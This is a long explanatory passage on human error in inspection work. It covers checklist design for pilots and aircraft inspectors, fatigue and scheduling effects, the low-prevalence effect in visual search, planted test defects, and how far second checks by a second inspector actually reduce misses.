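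Dismukes and Berman suggest two main reasons why a pilot might answer a checklist item without properly checking it. He may rely on his memory of setting the switch, which could be from a minute ago or from the previous flight in the same cockpit. Or he may look at the switch and see what he expects to see, because it has been in the right position on hundreds of earlier flights. Both explanations are plausible, though Dismukes and Berman call their psychological accounts somewhat speculative.

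In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual instead of automatic. The crew missed the setting during their preflight procedures and again on the checklists before engine start and after takeoff. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and failed to catch the omission with the checklist.

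### Reading first or confirming afterwards

People commonly use checklists in two ways. With a "read-do" list, the user reads and does one item at a time. With a "flow-then-check" list, the user does the whole job in a practised order, then uses a shorter list to confirm the most important steps.

Reading each step before doing it works better for rare tasks, because people don't have to remember the steps. Airlines use this method mainly for emergencies. Doing the work first and then confirming it against the checklist suits routine tasks, because an experienced person can work in an efficient order and then check the important items again.

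But people under time pressure tend to merge the two passes, as crews did in the 48 cases at the top of the table. At one airline, a pilot's tasks when preparing to land included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for warning flags. The checklist that followed repeated the first two steps but left out the scan. A pilot who went straight to the checklist would therefore complete every item without scanning the instruments. Only one of the 48 shortcuts was corrected, perhaps because the work looked finished.

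Aircraft inspectors can combine the two methods by reading the card at the aircraft and reviewing it before they sign. The FAA's researchers thought that even a final review would probably improve inspections, and the inspector who had skipped part of his area found three more defects after rereading his card. A final review doesn't replace reading the card at the start, because it can remind inspectors of places they forgot to search but can't reveal cracks they missed in places they did search.

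### Few items or many

Authors disagree about how long a checklist should be. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991), an engineer may want the checklist to cover every item because it is meant to verify that the whole aircraft is set up correctly, while a psychologist may reply that it has to suit the limitations of the people who use it.

A shorter list is easier to finish, leaves fewer places to lose track, and gives people less reason to take shortcuts. At one airline, the checklist repeated almost everything the pilots had just done, and Dismukes and Berman suspect this encouraged them to do the work only once.

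However, packing several checks into one item to make a list look shorter usually makes the list worse. For the item "Hydraulics", pilots were supposed to look at gauges on the forward panel and at pump switches overhead, then reply "Checked and on". Some looked only at the switches. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot facing a panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer calls out "Pressurization?", the pilot glances at one selector and replies "Set".

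One airline in the study had a checklist item, "Pressurization", that covered four switches and two indicators and called for the reply "Checked". The airline changed the item to "Bleeds and Packs", the systems that supply and condition the cabin air, with the reply "On and Auto". Dismukes and Berman thought this was more specific but still didn't direct pilots to everything they had to verify. They suggest adding a separate pressurisation item, for which the pilot might read out the pressure difference from the gauge. They concede that a longer list gives pilots more items to miss.

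The best items to cut are probably those that repeat recent work and whose failure would do little harm. An item that requires the inspector to look in two places should normally be split into two items, or at least require a reply that mentions both places.

### Room to follow a suspicion

A fixed list makes inspections comparable and makes it harder to talk an inspector out of an awkward check. But its author can include only the problems she has thought of. Inspectors in the FAA trial often went beyond the boundaries on the card to be sure they covered the area, and several said that supervisors at their own workplaces had questioned them for reporting defects outside such boundaries. An inspector who is questioned a few times will probably learn to stop at the boundary.

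The simplest remedy is a standing instruction to report anything suspicious, inside the boundary or not, with some time set aside to investigate it. The risk is that the inspector follows an interesting lead and never finishes the list. Dismukes and Berman advise pilots who are interrupted to pause and decide where and when they will return to the task. An inspector can similarly mark her place before leaving the list. The fixed items then set the minimum she must cover, and she can still investigate something the checklist's author didn't expect.

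### The dispute over surgical checklists

Surgeons have argued for years about whether checklists save lives. In 2009, researchers in eight hospitals reported a marked fall in deaths after operating teams adopted a surgical safety checklist, but a 2014 study of hospitals across Ontario found no statistically significant fall.

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Both compared patients before and after hospitals introduced checklists, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. The few hospitals that take part in a trial may have keen staff, extra training and researchers watching. When a whole province adopts a checklist, some teams may discuss each item while others tick the boxes after the patient is asleep, and hospitals could record both as using it. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small benefit.

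A difference in how teams used the checklist is a believable explanation, since trained pilots in the cockpit studies sometimes answered without looking, even with an observer sitting behind them. But those studies can't show that this happened in Ontario. To separate the effect of the checklist from other changes, researchers could introduce it at hospitals in a random order and watch how teams used it.

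### What a good item contains

A good checklist item specifies what to look at, what counts as a failure and what evidence to record. The table shows one way to rewrite a vague item for the half-hidden bulkhead crack.

| | Vague item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| What to look at | Bulkhead | Rear side of the bulkhead, along the whole edge of the stiffener's backing plate, including behind the fixture |
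| What counts as a failure | Poor condition | Any visible crack, whatever its length; if in doubt, request an eddy-current check |
| What evidence to leave | A tick | A photograph of the edge, and a note of any part you could not see |

To test the first part, the author can give the item to two inspectors separately and ask each to point to everything it covers. If they point to different places, she should rewrite it. This test would have exposed the problem with "from BS639 to BS727" in a few minutes.

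The second part deals with decision errors. Inspector 2 dismissed many of the cracks he noticed on the panels, and a photograph of a real crack beside one of a harmless scratch might have helped him. The item should also include a step for inspectors to follow when they are unsure, because otherwise each will set their own threshold for reporting. The checklist's writer can test the wording by showing several inspectors the same doubtful marks and checking whether they agree.

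For the third part, the checklist's writer should ask whether someone could supply the evidence without looking. Anybody can say "checked" from memory, but a pilot who has to read out the cabin pressure difference needs to look at the gauge, because the number changes during the flight. Photographing the bulkhead also requires someone to look at it, and lets a second person check for a crack that the first one missed. The note about hidden parts matters too, because most of this crack was out of sight, and a clean photograph of the visible part would not show whether the rest was sound. Photographs take time to make and review, so the writer might reserve them for the items that would be most dangerous to miss.

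## Scheduling inspectors: fatigue, time pressure and rare defects

An inspector with good eyesight and a clear job card may still find fewer defects at the end of a shift than at the start. People usually blame fatigue, a word they use for at least four different problems. The inspector may be short of sleep or working at an hour when she would normally be asleep. She may have slept well but lost concentration after two hours of looking at rivets. She may be alert but rushing to get home. Or she may have seen so many sound rivets that she has stopped expecting a crack.

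Fatigue, time pressure and rare defects need different remedies. Extra sleep will not help an inspector who is rushing to collect her children, and a shorter shift does little for one who has not seen a real crack for a year.

### Lost sleep and night work

The body clock makes people less alert at night even when they are rested, and people who sleep during the day usually sleep less. An inspector who has just switched from day shifts to nights therefore tends to work when she is least alert, and after too little sleep.

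Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), had eleven inspectors each spend six days scanning a simulated fuselage seam with an eddy-current probe, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.K. CAA Cites Inadequately Defined Inspection Procedures* (1995). Three worked day shifts in a pleasant laboratory. The other eight worked two night sessions, a day and a half of day shifts and then two more night sessions. Their room was at 30°C, and the researchers interrupted them and moved them to other tasks without warning.

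Those eight inspectors missed only 21 of 2,857 cracks, less than 1 percent. The researchers found no connection between errors and working conditions, interruptions or session length. Inspectors made a greater share of their mistakes on midweek day shifts.

This is weak evidence that night work is harmless. One man made 17 of the 21 misses. He held a straight-edge against the fuselage by hand, so it slipped, and he scanned faster than the procedure allowed. His results improved once he taped the straight-edge in place, as the others did. The other seven inspectors missed four cracks between them, too few to show a difference between night and day even if night work had doubled their error rate. The inspectors named sleeping difficulties, boredom and heat as major problems.

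Regulators restrict working hours far less for maintenance staff than for pilots. The long-standing American rule requires airlines to give maintenance workers, including inspectors, 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent within a calendar month. It doesn't limit the length of a shift. European rules require maintenance companies to consider the limits of human performance when they plan tasks and shifts, but let them set the hours.

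A weekly day off does not help an inspector on her first night shift. An airline can protect her through the roster, for example by giving the most critical inspections to someone who has worked days all week. The case for doing this comes from general knowledge about sleep, because the CAA's researchers did not compare rosters or measure how many more cracks inspectors would find.

### Long watches

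In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed more and more of the double jumps over two hours, and much of the decline had appeared by the end of the first half-hour.

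Unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment, a crack stays where it is, so an inspector who daydreams for five seconds can look at the rivet again. The results for brief signals therefore don't justify limiting every inspection to half an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the older experiments, where people watched for brief signals, and medical screening, where an image stays up until the expert moves on.

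For the FAA, Richard Thackray tested 37 people with no inspection training on a task closer to inspection. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Test Scores for Mechanical Ability and Concentration Appear to Be Valid Predictors* (1996) reports that each person checked 600 rivets on a computer that simulated an eddy-current meter. They worked at their own pace in two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. On average, they missed 5.2 percent of the faulty rivets in the first session and 10.1 percent in the second.

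The miss rate nearly doubled, so Thackray seems too relaxed in calling the changes relatively small and suggesting they might have no practical significance. False calls stayed at about 1.2 percent, so a stricter threshold for reporting defects doesn't alone explain the extra misses. The participants also sped up, from 12.4 to 10.9 seconds a rivet, perhaps because they were bored or practised. Professional inspectors might behave differently, and researchers found no decline among the CAA's inspectors that they could link to sessions of up to two hours.

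Breaks did not prevent accuracy from falling in Thackray's study, where participants had a rest break in each session and could take short breaks whenever they liked. The study can't show how much worse they would have done without the breaks.

In the CAA's videos, some inspectors paused during a scan and resumed further along the row, leaving a gap. Others looked away from the screen at the wrong moment. An eddy-current signal disappears when the probe moves on, so an inspector who looks away can miss it, as could someone watching Mackworth's clock. Inspectors can reduce the risk of missing a defect by marking the last fastener they scanned before stopping, and by going back a few fasteners when they restart.

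### The last visit of the day

Restaurant inspectors work alone, visit several sites a day and record when each visit starts and ends, so their records are useful for studying how scheduling affects inspections. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, a county in Illinois and a county in New Jersey. On average, a visit lasted about an hour and inspectors cited 2.4 violations.

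Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same site on different days, because simply comparing morning and afternoon visits could mislead. If an inspector always started with a dirty fish restaurant and finished with a clean bakery, she would cite fewer violations in the afternoon even if she worked just as carefully. Ibanez and Toffel also adjusted for the month, the year, the type of inspection, how many times the site had been inspected and the period of the day.

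In the working paper *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel used restaurants' previous results to check whether inspectors saved those they expected to do well for late in the day. Restaurants with more past violations were inspected very slightly later, which would have hidden any fall in recorded violations over the day. Inspectors also told them that kitchens often get dirtier as the day goes on, and that many violations, such as a broken sink or poor labelling, don't change within a day.

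Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 3.7 percent fewer violations at a site for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. Inspectors cited a further 5 percent fewer when the length of the site's previous inspection suggested that the visit would run past their usual finishing time. By these estimates, an inspector who starts her last visit after three hours of inspections and expects it to run late will cite about 15 percent fewer violations than if she had visited the same site first thing in the morning with no risk of running late. At an average site, this comes to roughly one unreported violation in every three such visits.

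Tired inspectors seem to find less in the same time, while hurried inspectors leave sooner. After each extra hour of inspecting, the next visit was 3.1 percent shorter and the inspector cited fewer violations per hour. When a visit was at risk of running late, it was 4.3 percent shorter, but citations per hour did not fall significantly. Hurried inspectors also seem to have dropped less important items. They cited about 6 percent fewer noncritical violations, such as improper use of gloves, but Ibanez and Toffel found no evidence that they cited fewer critical violations, which lead more directly to illness.

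Nobody knows how many violations there were at these sites. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there, so they count any fall in citations as missed violations. Their interviews with inspectors supported this assumption, and it is reasonable for something as clear as a broken sink, but less safe for borderline judgements, where a tired inspector might just be more lenient and a strict one might cite something that isn't a violation.

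Visits that began between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. produced about 5 percent fewer citations than visits at other times, after the adjustments for hours worked and running late. Inspectors may have missed more violations during those hours, or the kitchens may have had fewer.

### The effect of the previous site

Each extra violation at one site also led the inspector to cite about 1.7 percent more violations at the next. If the first site had clearly deteriorated since its last inspection, she cited about 8 percent more at the next, but an improvement had no detectable effect. The effect was about as strong between the last site of one day and the first site of the next as between two visits on the same day.

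Ibanez and Toffel suggest that visiting a site with many violations puts inspectors in a worse mood and makes them expect more violations at the next one. The inspectors spent hardly any longer at the next site, and mostly cited more violations in the same time.

The study's best-known figure is that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if managers removed the effects of long days and late finishes and doubled the effect of the previous site. This is a calculation from the estimates, and nobody has tried it. Managers may also have no way to double the effect of the previous site except by sending inspectors to worse restaurants. A more realistic target is the working paper's figure of about 4.5 percent more citations from removing only the effects of long days and late finishes.

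A manager could get some of that improvement by spreading the work evenly. Suppose an inspector has six one-hour visits to make in two days. If she makes five on Monday and one on Tuesday, she has already inspected for an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes that day when she starts a visit. If she makes three each day, the average is one hour. At 3.7 percent an hour, the shortfall in citations drops from about 6 percent to just under 4, without adding paid hours. Ibanez and Toffel propose spreading visits this way and report that inspectors said it was often feasible. They found no clear benefit from longer breaks between visits.

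Managers should be more careful about exploiting the previous-site effect. An inspector could visit the site with the worst record first, while she is fresh, and might then look harder at the next. But the owner of the second restaurant could fairly object if his score depended on which restaurant was inspected before his. Changing the order each round would at least stop the same site from always coming last or always following a bad one.

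### Defects that hardly ever appear

Restaurant inspectors find violations on most visits, but an aircraft inspector may check thousands of fasteners without finding a crack. The share of inspected items that are defective is called the prevalence, and people miss a larger share of defects when it is low.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

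Part of the explanation is that inspectors require stronger evidence before reporting a rare defect, which is partly sensible. Suppose an inspector wants to make as few errors as possible, so she reports a mark whenever it is more likely than not to be a crack. If half of all rivets are cracked, she should report any mark that is more common on cracked rivets than on sound ones. If one rivet in 100 is cracked, she should report a mark only if it is more than 99 times as common on cracked rivets. But this assumes that a miss and a false call are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, she should use the same threshold as if half the rivets were cracked. An inspector who allows for how rare cracks are, but not for how dangerous they are, will report too few cracks.

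Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find a smaller share of them, make fewer false calls and spend less time searching images that contain no target. The drop in false calls suggests that people need stronger evidence before they report a target, and the shorter searches suggest that they give up sooner.

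Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1 percent of all the cases did. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

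The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20 percent of the healthy cases compared with 27 percent in the study session. This is consistent with a stricter threshold, though the difference was not statistically significant. A stricter threshold probably doesn't explain all the extra missed cancers. If the radiologists had been equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue in both settings, the fall in false alarms would imply that they missed about 17 percent of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30 percent. The 17 percent estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases.

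Besides prevalence, the settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm. Readers may have reported doubtful marks more freely in the study session, where a false alarm did not send a healthy woman for more tests as it would in the clinic. The ideal experiment would have raised prevalence in the clinic itself, but Evans and colleagues could not run it because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

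One kind of defect can be rare even when defects in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game where players look for illegal items in baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the gap is very large.

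Something similar happened in the CAA's trial. Inspectors also had to report the faint signals typical of thick paint, which can hide a crack. For the eight inspectors on the harsher schedule, about one fastener in 2,400 gave these signals, while about one in 70 had a crack. They missed less than 1 percent of the cracks but 54 of the 81 thick-paint signals. The faintness of the signals must account for some of these misses. The researchers also thought that inspectors had concentrated on finding cracks, which they saw as their main task, and neglected the other things they had to report.

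Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets and how often it happens. Some laboratory misses may be slips, where someone presses "absent" out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain that letting people correct their last answer removes the increase in misses for rare targets in simple searches but not in harder ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the idea that people give up too soon. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

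### Putting known defects into routine work

Several plausible remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers forced people to wait before answering, showed them half of the image at a time, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts they hadn't looked at. Requiring inspectors to spend at least ten minutes on each panel might therefore achieve very little.

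Adding targets works better. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2 percent of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 extra images at intervals. Half of these images contained a target, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. With these blocks, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also reported more targets that weren't there, so much of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a target. The effect of a block wears off within a few dozen images.

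Becker and colleagues instead scattered extra images containing known targets through the work. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and for a letter O in later experiments. In one experiment, 32 students found 68 percent of the targets without the extra images and 76 percent with them. Eye tracking showed that the students looked at about as many shapes in both cases, but with the extra images they looked sooner at shapes resembling the most common known target.

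Planting only one kind of defect may not help inspectors find other kinds. In another of the experiments, the students searched for both letters, but some of them saw only one in the planted images. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An airline that planted only cracks probably wouldn't help its inspectors notice corrosion, and no one can plant a type of defect that nobody has thought of.

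Chen and Howe obtained a less encouraging result. They used faint targets on a noisy background. Targets appeared in 4 percent of the ordinary images, and Chen and Howe added enough known targets to raise the total to 44 percent. They compared one person searching this mixture with two people searching the ordinary images separately. With the added targets, people reported more real targets but also made more false calls, and their ability to tell targets from noise did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

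These results may conflict less than they seem to. False calls were so rare in Becker's experiments, at around 1 or 2 percent, that a lower threshold would have been hard to detect. A lower threshold can still be worth having where false calls are easy to check.

The number of planted defects matters too. Planted images made up about a sixth of the work in Becker's first experiment and about two-fifths in Chen and Howe's. Evans and colleagues planted cancers so slowly that radiologists didn't notice, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of them. So an occasional planted defect can measure how well inspectors are doing, but probably won't change what they expect to find. At one planted fault a week, an inspector would need more than six months to catch the 29 in a row that support a detection rate of 90 percent.

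Many countries already require airports to plant threats. X-ray machines add a false image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag and alert the screener at once if she spots it. Becker and colleagues note that airports have mainly used this for training and for monitoring screeners. Planting physical defects is harder, because an airline can't cut cracks into an aircraft that will carry passengers. It could mix cracked sample parts into a batch of removed parts, or add photographs of known cracks to those an inspector reviews. Someone has to record every planted defect and remove each one afterwards. In the mammogram study, the computer alerted radiologists to a planted case only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and no result from a planted case entered a patient's record.

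Adding targets can work even when inspectors know about it. Chen and Howe told their participants that they were adding targets, and why, and the participants still reported more of the real ones.

### A sample day

The timetable below is for an aircraft inspector who works from 07:00 to 15:30 and has had a full night's sleep. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence is stronger for some choices than for others.

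| Time | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Read the job cards, then judge 20 photographs or sample parts, half of them defective, with the answers given after each | Raises her expectation of finding something; include every type of defect on the day's cards, especially the rarest |
| 07:30 | Inspect the area where a miss would be most dangerous | She has done no inspecting yet that day |
| 09:00 | Write up the findings and take a break | Stopping at the end of an area avoids losing her place; the evidence that breaks help is weak, but they cost little |
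| 09:30 | Judge ten more samples, then inspect the second area | The effect of the first samples has probably worn off |
| 11:00 | Explain the findings to the mechanics and do other work away from the aircraft | Keeps down the hours of inspecting before the afternoon |
| 12:00 | Lunch | |
| 12:30 | Inspect the shortest and least critical area | If she finds less in the afternoon, the misses matter less |
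| 13:45 | Start another inspection only if the same job took less than an hour last time | Removes the temptation to rush in order to leave on time |
| 15:00 | Review the cards, sign for finished work and list what remains for the next inspector | She can leave a job unfinished without having to sign for it |

Under this schedule she inspects for four to five hours of an eight-and-a-half-hour shift, which some airlines will find too expensive. They could keep the samples and the early start only for critical areas. If an aircraft arrives at 14:30 and has to leave that evening, the supervisor should give it to an inspector who started at noon instead of asking this one to stay late.

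An airline could test whether the order of work affects detection by planting similar defects at 08:00 and 14:00 for several months, then comparing each inspector's morning and afternoon results. It would need to plant many defects, because an inspector who finds nearly all of them at both times leaves too few misses to compare.

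## Choosing inspectors and adding a second check

An employer who wants to miss fewer defects can look for better inspectors or have two people check the same thing. Both help, but less than people tend to expect, because good inspectors are hard to identify from their records and a second person often misses the same defects as the first. If the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspectors, they may also have reasons not to report what they see.

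### Choosing the inspector

In the FAA's study, inspectors with more years in aviation tended to do better, and so did those who took longer over their work. Inspectors with poorer peripheral vision did worse on some tasks, which makes sense because people use peripheral vision to search. But these patterns are a weak basis for hiring, because the study had only twelve inspectors, all with at least eight years in aviation.

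The flashlight experiment gives a better idea of how much professional experience helps. The 12 inspectors who took part found 50 percent of the cracks, and the 12 participants who were not inspectors found 45 percent. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the gaps between individual inspectors in the main trial.

Recent practice was no better at predicting who would find the cracks. The only inspector who missed the matching pair on the left and right sides of the 737 had not inspected that area on a 737 for two years, the longest gap in the group. But another inspector with a gap of about two years found both. One inspector who found a different pair of cracks had never inspected that part of a 737, while one who missed them had inspected it six months earlier.

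Training and experience also seem to matter for auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or less experience, and when all their members were men. Nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so the study can't show which teams were right.

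All this supports Campbell's advice to qualify inspectors by testing them, preferably on the same kind of work as the job.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose an inspector misses 25 percent of the cracks in a row of fasteners, and a checker who goes over the row afterwards also misses 25 percent. If the checker is just as likely to find a crack the inspector missed as any other crack, the two checks are independent. Together they then miss 25 percent of 25 percent, or 6.25 percent, of the cracks.

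In practice, the checker usually finds a smaller share of the cracks that the inspector missed. Dependence is the degree to which a second checker tends to miss what the first one missed. In their 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants, Swain and Guttmann proposed a simple way to allow for it. In their formulas, N is the checker's miss rate if his work is independent of the inspector's.

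| Dependence | Share of the inspector's misses that the checker also misses | If N is 25% | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 25% | 6.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 29% | 7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 36% | 9% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 63% | 16% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 25% |

The formulas raise the checker's miss rate from N toward 100 percent, by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate dependence, and half for high dependence.

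Dependence between two inspectors matters most when both are very reliable. If each misses 1 percent of defects, two independent checks miss 1 defect in 10,000, while two highly dependent checks miss about 1 in 200. An engineer who multiplies the miss rates would underestimate the misses by a factor of about 50.

The fractions in the formulas are based on judgement, and Swain and Guttmann had tasks like setting valves in mind, so the formulas give only rough estimates for an inspection. Researchers are still revising the approach. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park try to base the formulas on experimental data, and the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model that draws on cognitive science.

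The analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same order may easily repeat a mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes this less likely, but if they wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, they may misread it both times. Waiting a day before checking again helps with arithmetic but helps much less with a misunderstood instruction, because they will probably read it the same way the next day.

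*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) makes a similar distinction for nuclear operators. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to get her next action wrong, whereas one who has misunderstood the situation will probably keep making mistakes until something changes her mind. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee independence, because people in the same organisation can share the same wrong belief.

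New information can stop one mistake from making the next more likely. In one incident at a shut-down reactor, a relief valve opened by accident and the water level dropped about 15 inches before the operators stopped the leak 17 minutes later. Analysts had to estimate what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the leak. Whaley and Kelly argue that this mistake would not have made the operators more likely to fail at the next step, adding water, because the pumps would have begun to malfunction and set off alarms, making it hard for the operators to keep believing that nothing was wrong.

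A second checker who reads the same job card and looks at the same rivets from the same angle gets no such alarm. If the card leaves out part of the area, both people will probably skip it.

### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Two inspectors can miss the same flaws even if they work independently, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Suppose an aircraft has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and any inspector misses 10 percent of the easy flaws and 90 percent of the hard ones. Each inspector misses 50 flaws on average, and 41 of the 100 flaws will on average be missed by both. Multiplying the inspectors' overall miss rates would give an estimate of only 25.

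They actually miss about 41. Of the 50 easy flaws, they both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or half a flaw on average. Of the 50 hard ones, they both miss 90 percent of 90 percent, or 40.5. The general formula is

share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across flaws

In this example, the average miss rate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the chance that both inspectors miss a flaw is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The variance can't be negative, so if two equally good inspectors work separately, differences between flaws can only make the second check less useful than you would expect from multiplying their average miss rates.

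The 737 in the FAA trial had this mixture of easy and hard flaws. The table groups the plane's 64 scored flaws by how many of the twelve inspectors reported each one.

| Inspectors who reported the flaw | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 13 |
| 5 to 8 | 19 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 |
| 1 | 13 |

On average, an inspector missed 59 percent of the flaws. With two inspectors picked at random from the trial, 41 percent of the flaws were missed by both, compared with about 35 percent if misses were independent. Adding a third inspector would lower the share missed by all of them to about 30 percent, compared with 21 percent under independence.

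When one inspector missed a crack, there was a 68 percent chance that another inspector would miss it too. On Swain and Guttmann's scale, that falls between moderate and high dependence, even though the inspectors worked separately. The true figure is probably higher, because the list leaves out any crack that all twelve inspectors missed.

Hard flaws also make it less reliable to estimate how many defects remain by comparing two inspectors' findings. If one inspector finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the second inspector found half of the first one's defects. If the second inspector's 15 defects are also half of the total, there are 30 defects. The two inspectors found 25 between them, so 5 are left.

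This only works if every flaw is equally easy to find. In the example with 100 flaws, each inspector finds 50 on average, and 41 of those are found by both. The method gives an estimated total of 50 × 50/41, or about 61. The inspectors have found 59 flaws between them, so they would conclude that only two remain, when the true number is 41. Agreement between two inspectors may only mean that they both found the easy flaws.

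### When the two disagree

An employer who uses two inspectors has to decide what to do when only one of them reports a defect. If the employer acts on every report, the pair will find more defects but also make more false calls. Two independent inspectors who each make false calls on 6 percent of sound fasteners will together report almost 12 percent of them as defective.

If the employer acts only when both people report the same defect, false calls almost disappear, but misses increase. Two independent inspectors who each miss 25 percent of defects would both report only 56 percent of them, fewer than either would report alone.

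The same thing happens when a supervisor reviews only the defects an inspector reported. He can reject her false calls, but he can't find the defects she missed, because he never looks at the items she passed. This kind of review might suit a factory that scraps too many good parts, but an airline worried about missed cracks needs someone to recheck the fasteners that passed.

### Second checks at work

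Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent double check, each nurse works out the drug and the dose alone before they compare answers. One nurse can save time by holding up the syringe and asking the other to confirm that it contains 5 millilitres, but then the second nurse knows the expected answer before she looks.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but hardly ever independently. Double checks done this way led to little difference in the number or seriousness of errors compared with a check by one nurse.

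When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors were less common and less serious. The nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, and paid more attention to the answer. The study was not randomised, so the medicines, patients or nurses may also have differed in ways that affected the results. Still, it is good evidence that a hospital can follow a double-checking rule almost perfectly and get little benefit from it.

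In its weapons-parts trial, Sandia tested whether it would be more efficient to send only the doubtful items to a second person. The items were foil tabs that an earlier inspector had been unsure about, and See concluded that the method was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve overall accuracy.

One likely reason is that people can only feel unsure about something they have noticed. If an inspector never sees a tear, she will probably feel confident that the part is sound, and nobody will look at it again. Confidence ratings are therefore a poor way to catch search errors.

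### Familiar inspectors and expected visits

An inspector who returns to the same site every year learns where its problems tend to be. She may also get used to them or grow friendly with the manager, and the manager learns what she checks.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration with later product recalls. Poor inspection results helped predict recalls, but less so when the inspector had already visited the plant. Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before.

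In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. In their raw data, inspectors new to a restaurant reported about 13 percent more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. This was partly because some inspectors are stricter than others, and partly because new inspectors seemed to notice more, having not inspected the restaurant before.

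A restaurant might also have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed what the inspector cited on the first. In that case the inspection worked, and changing the inspector wouldn't add anything. The recall study is more worrying because the inspector's report became a worse predictor of recalls, which happen outside the inspection.

If inspectors change at every visit, a newcomer may not know where the usual problems are. An employer can keep most of that knowledge by sending one person who knows the site and one who doesn't, and replacing the first after a few visits. The two should search separately before they talk, or the newcomer may just follow the other's lead.

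People under inspection can also prepare if they know when the inspector will come. A restaurant owner may expect a visit because inspections happen at regular intervals, or because he sees the inspector next door. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2021) examines how such anticipation relates to compliance with food-safety rules.

There is clear evidence that American nursing homes prepare for inspections. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found in payroll records that daily staffing rose before and during the annual inspection and fell afterwards. An inspector who counted the nurses correctly would still have overestimated staffing on an ordinary day.

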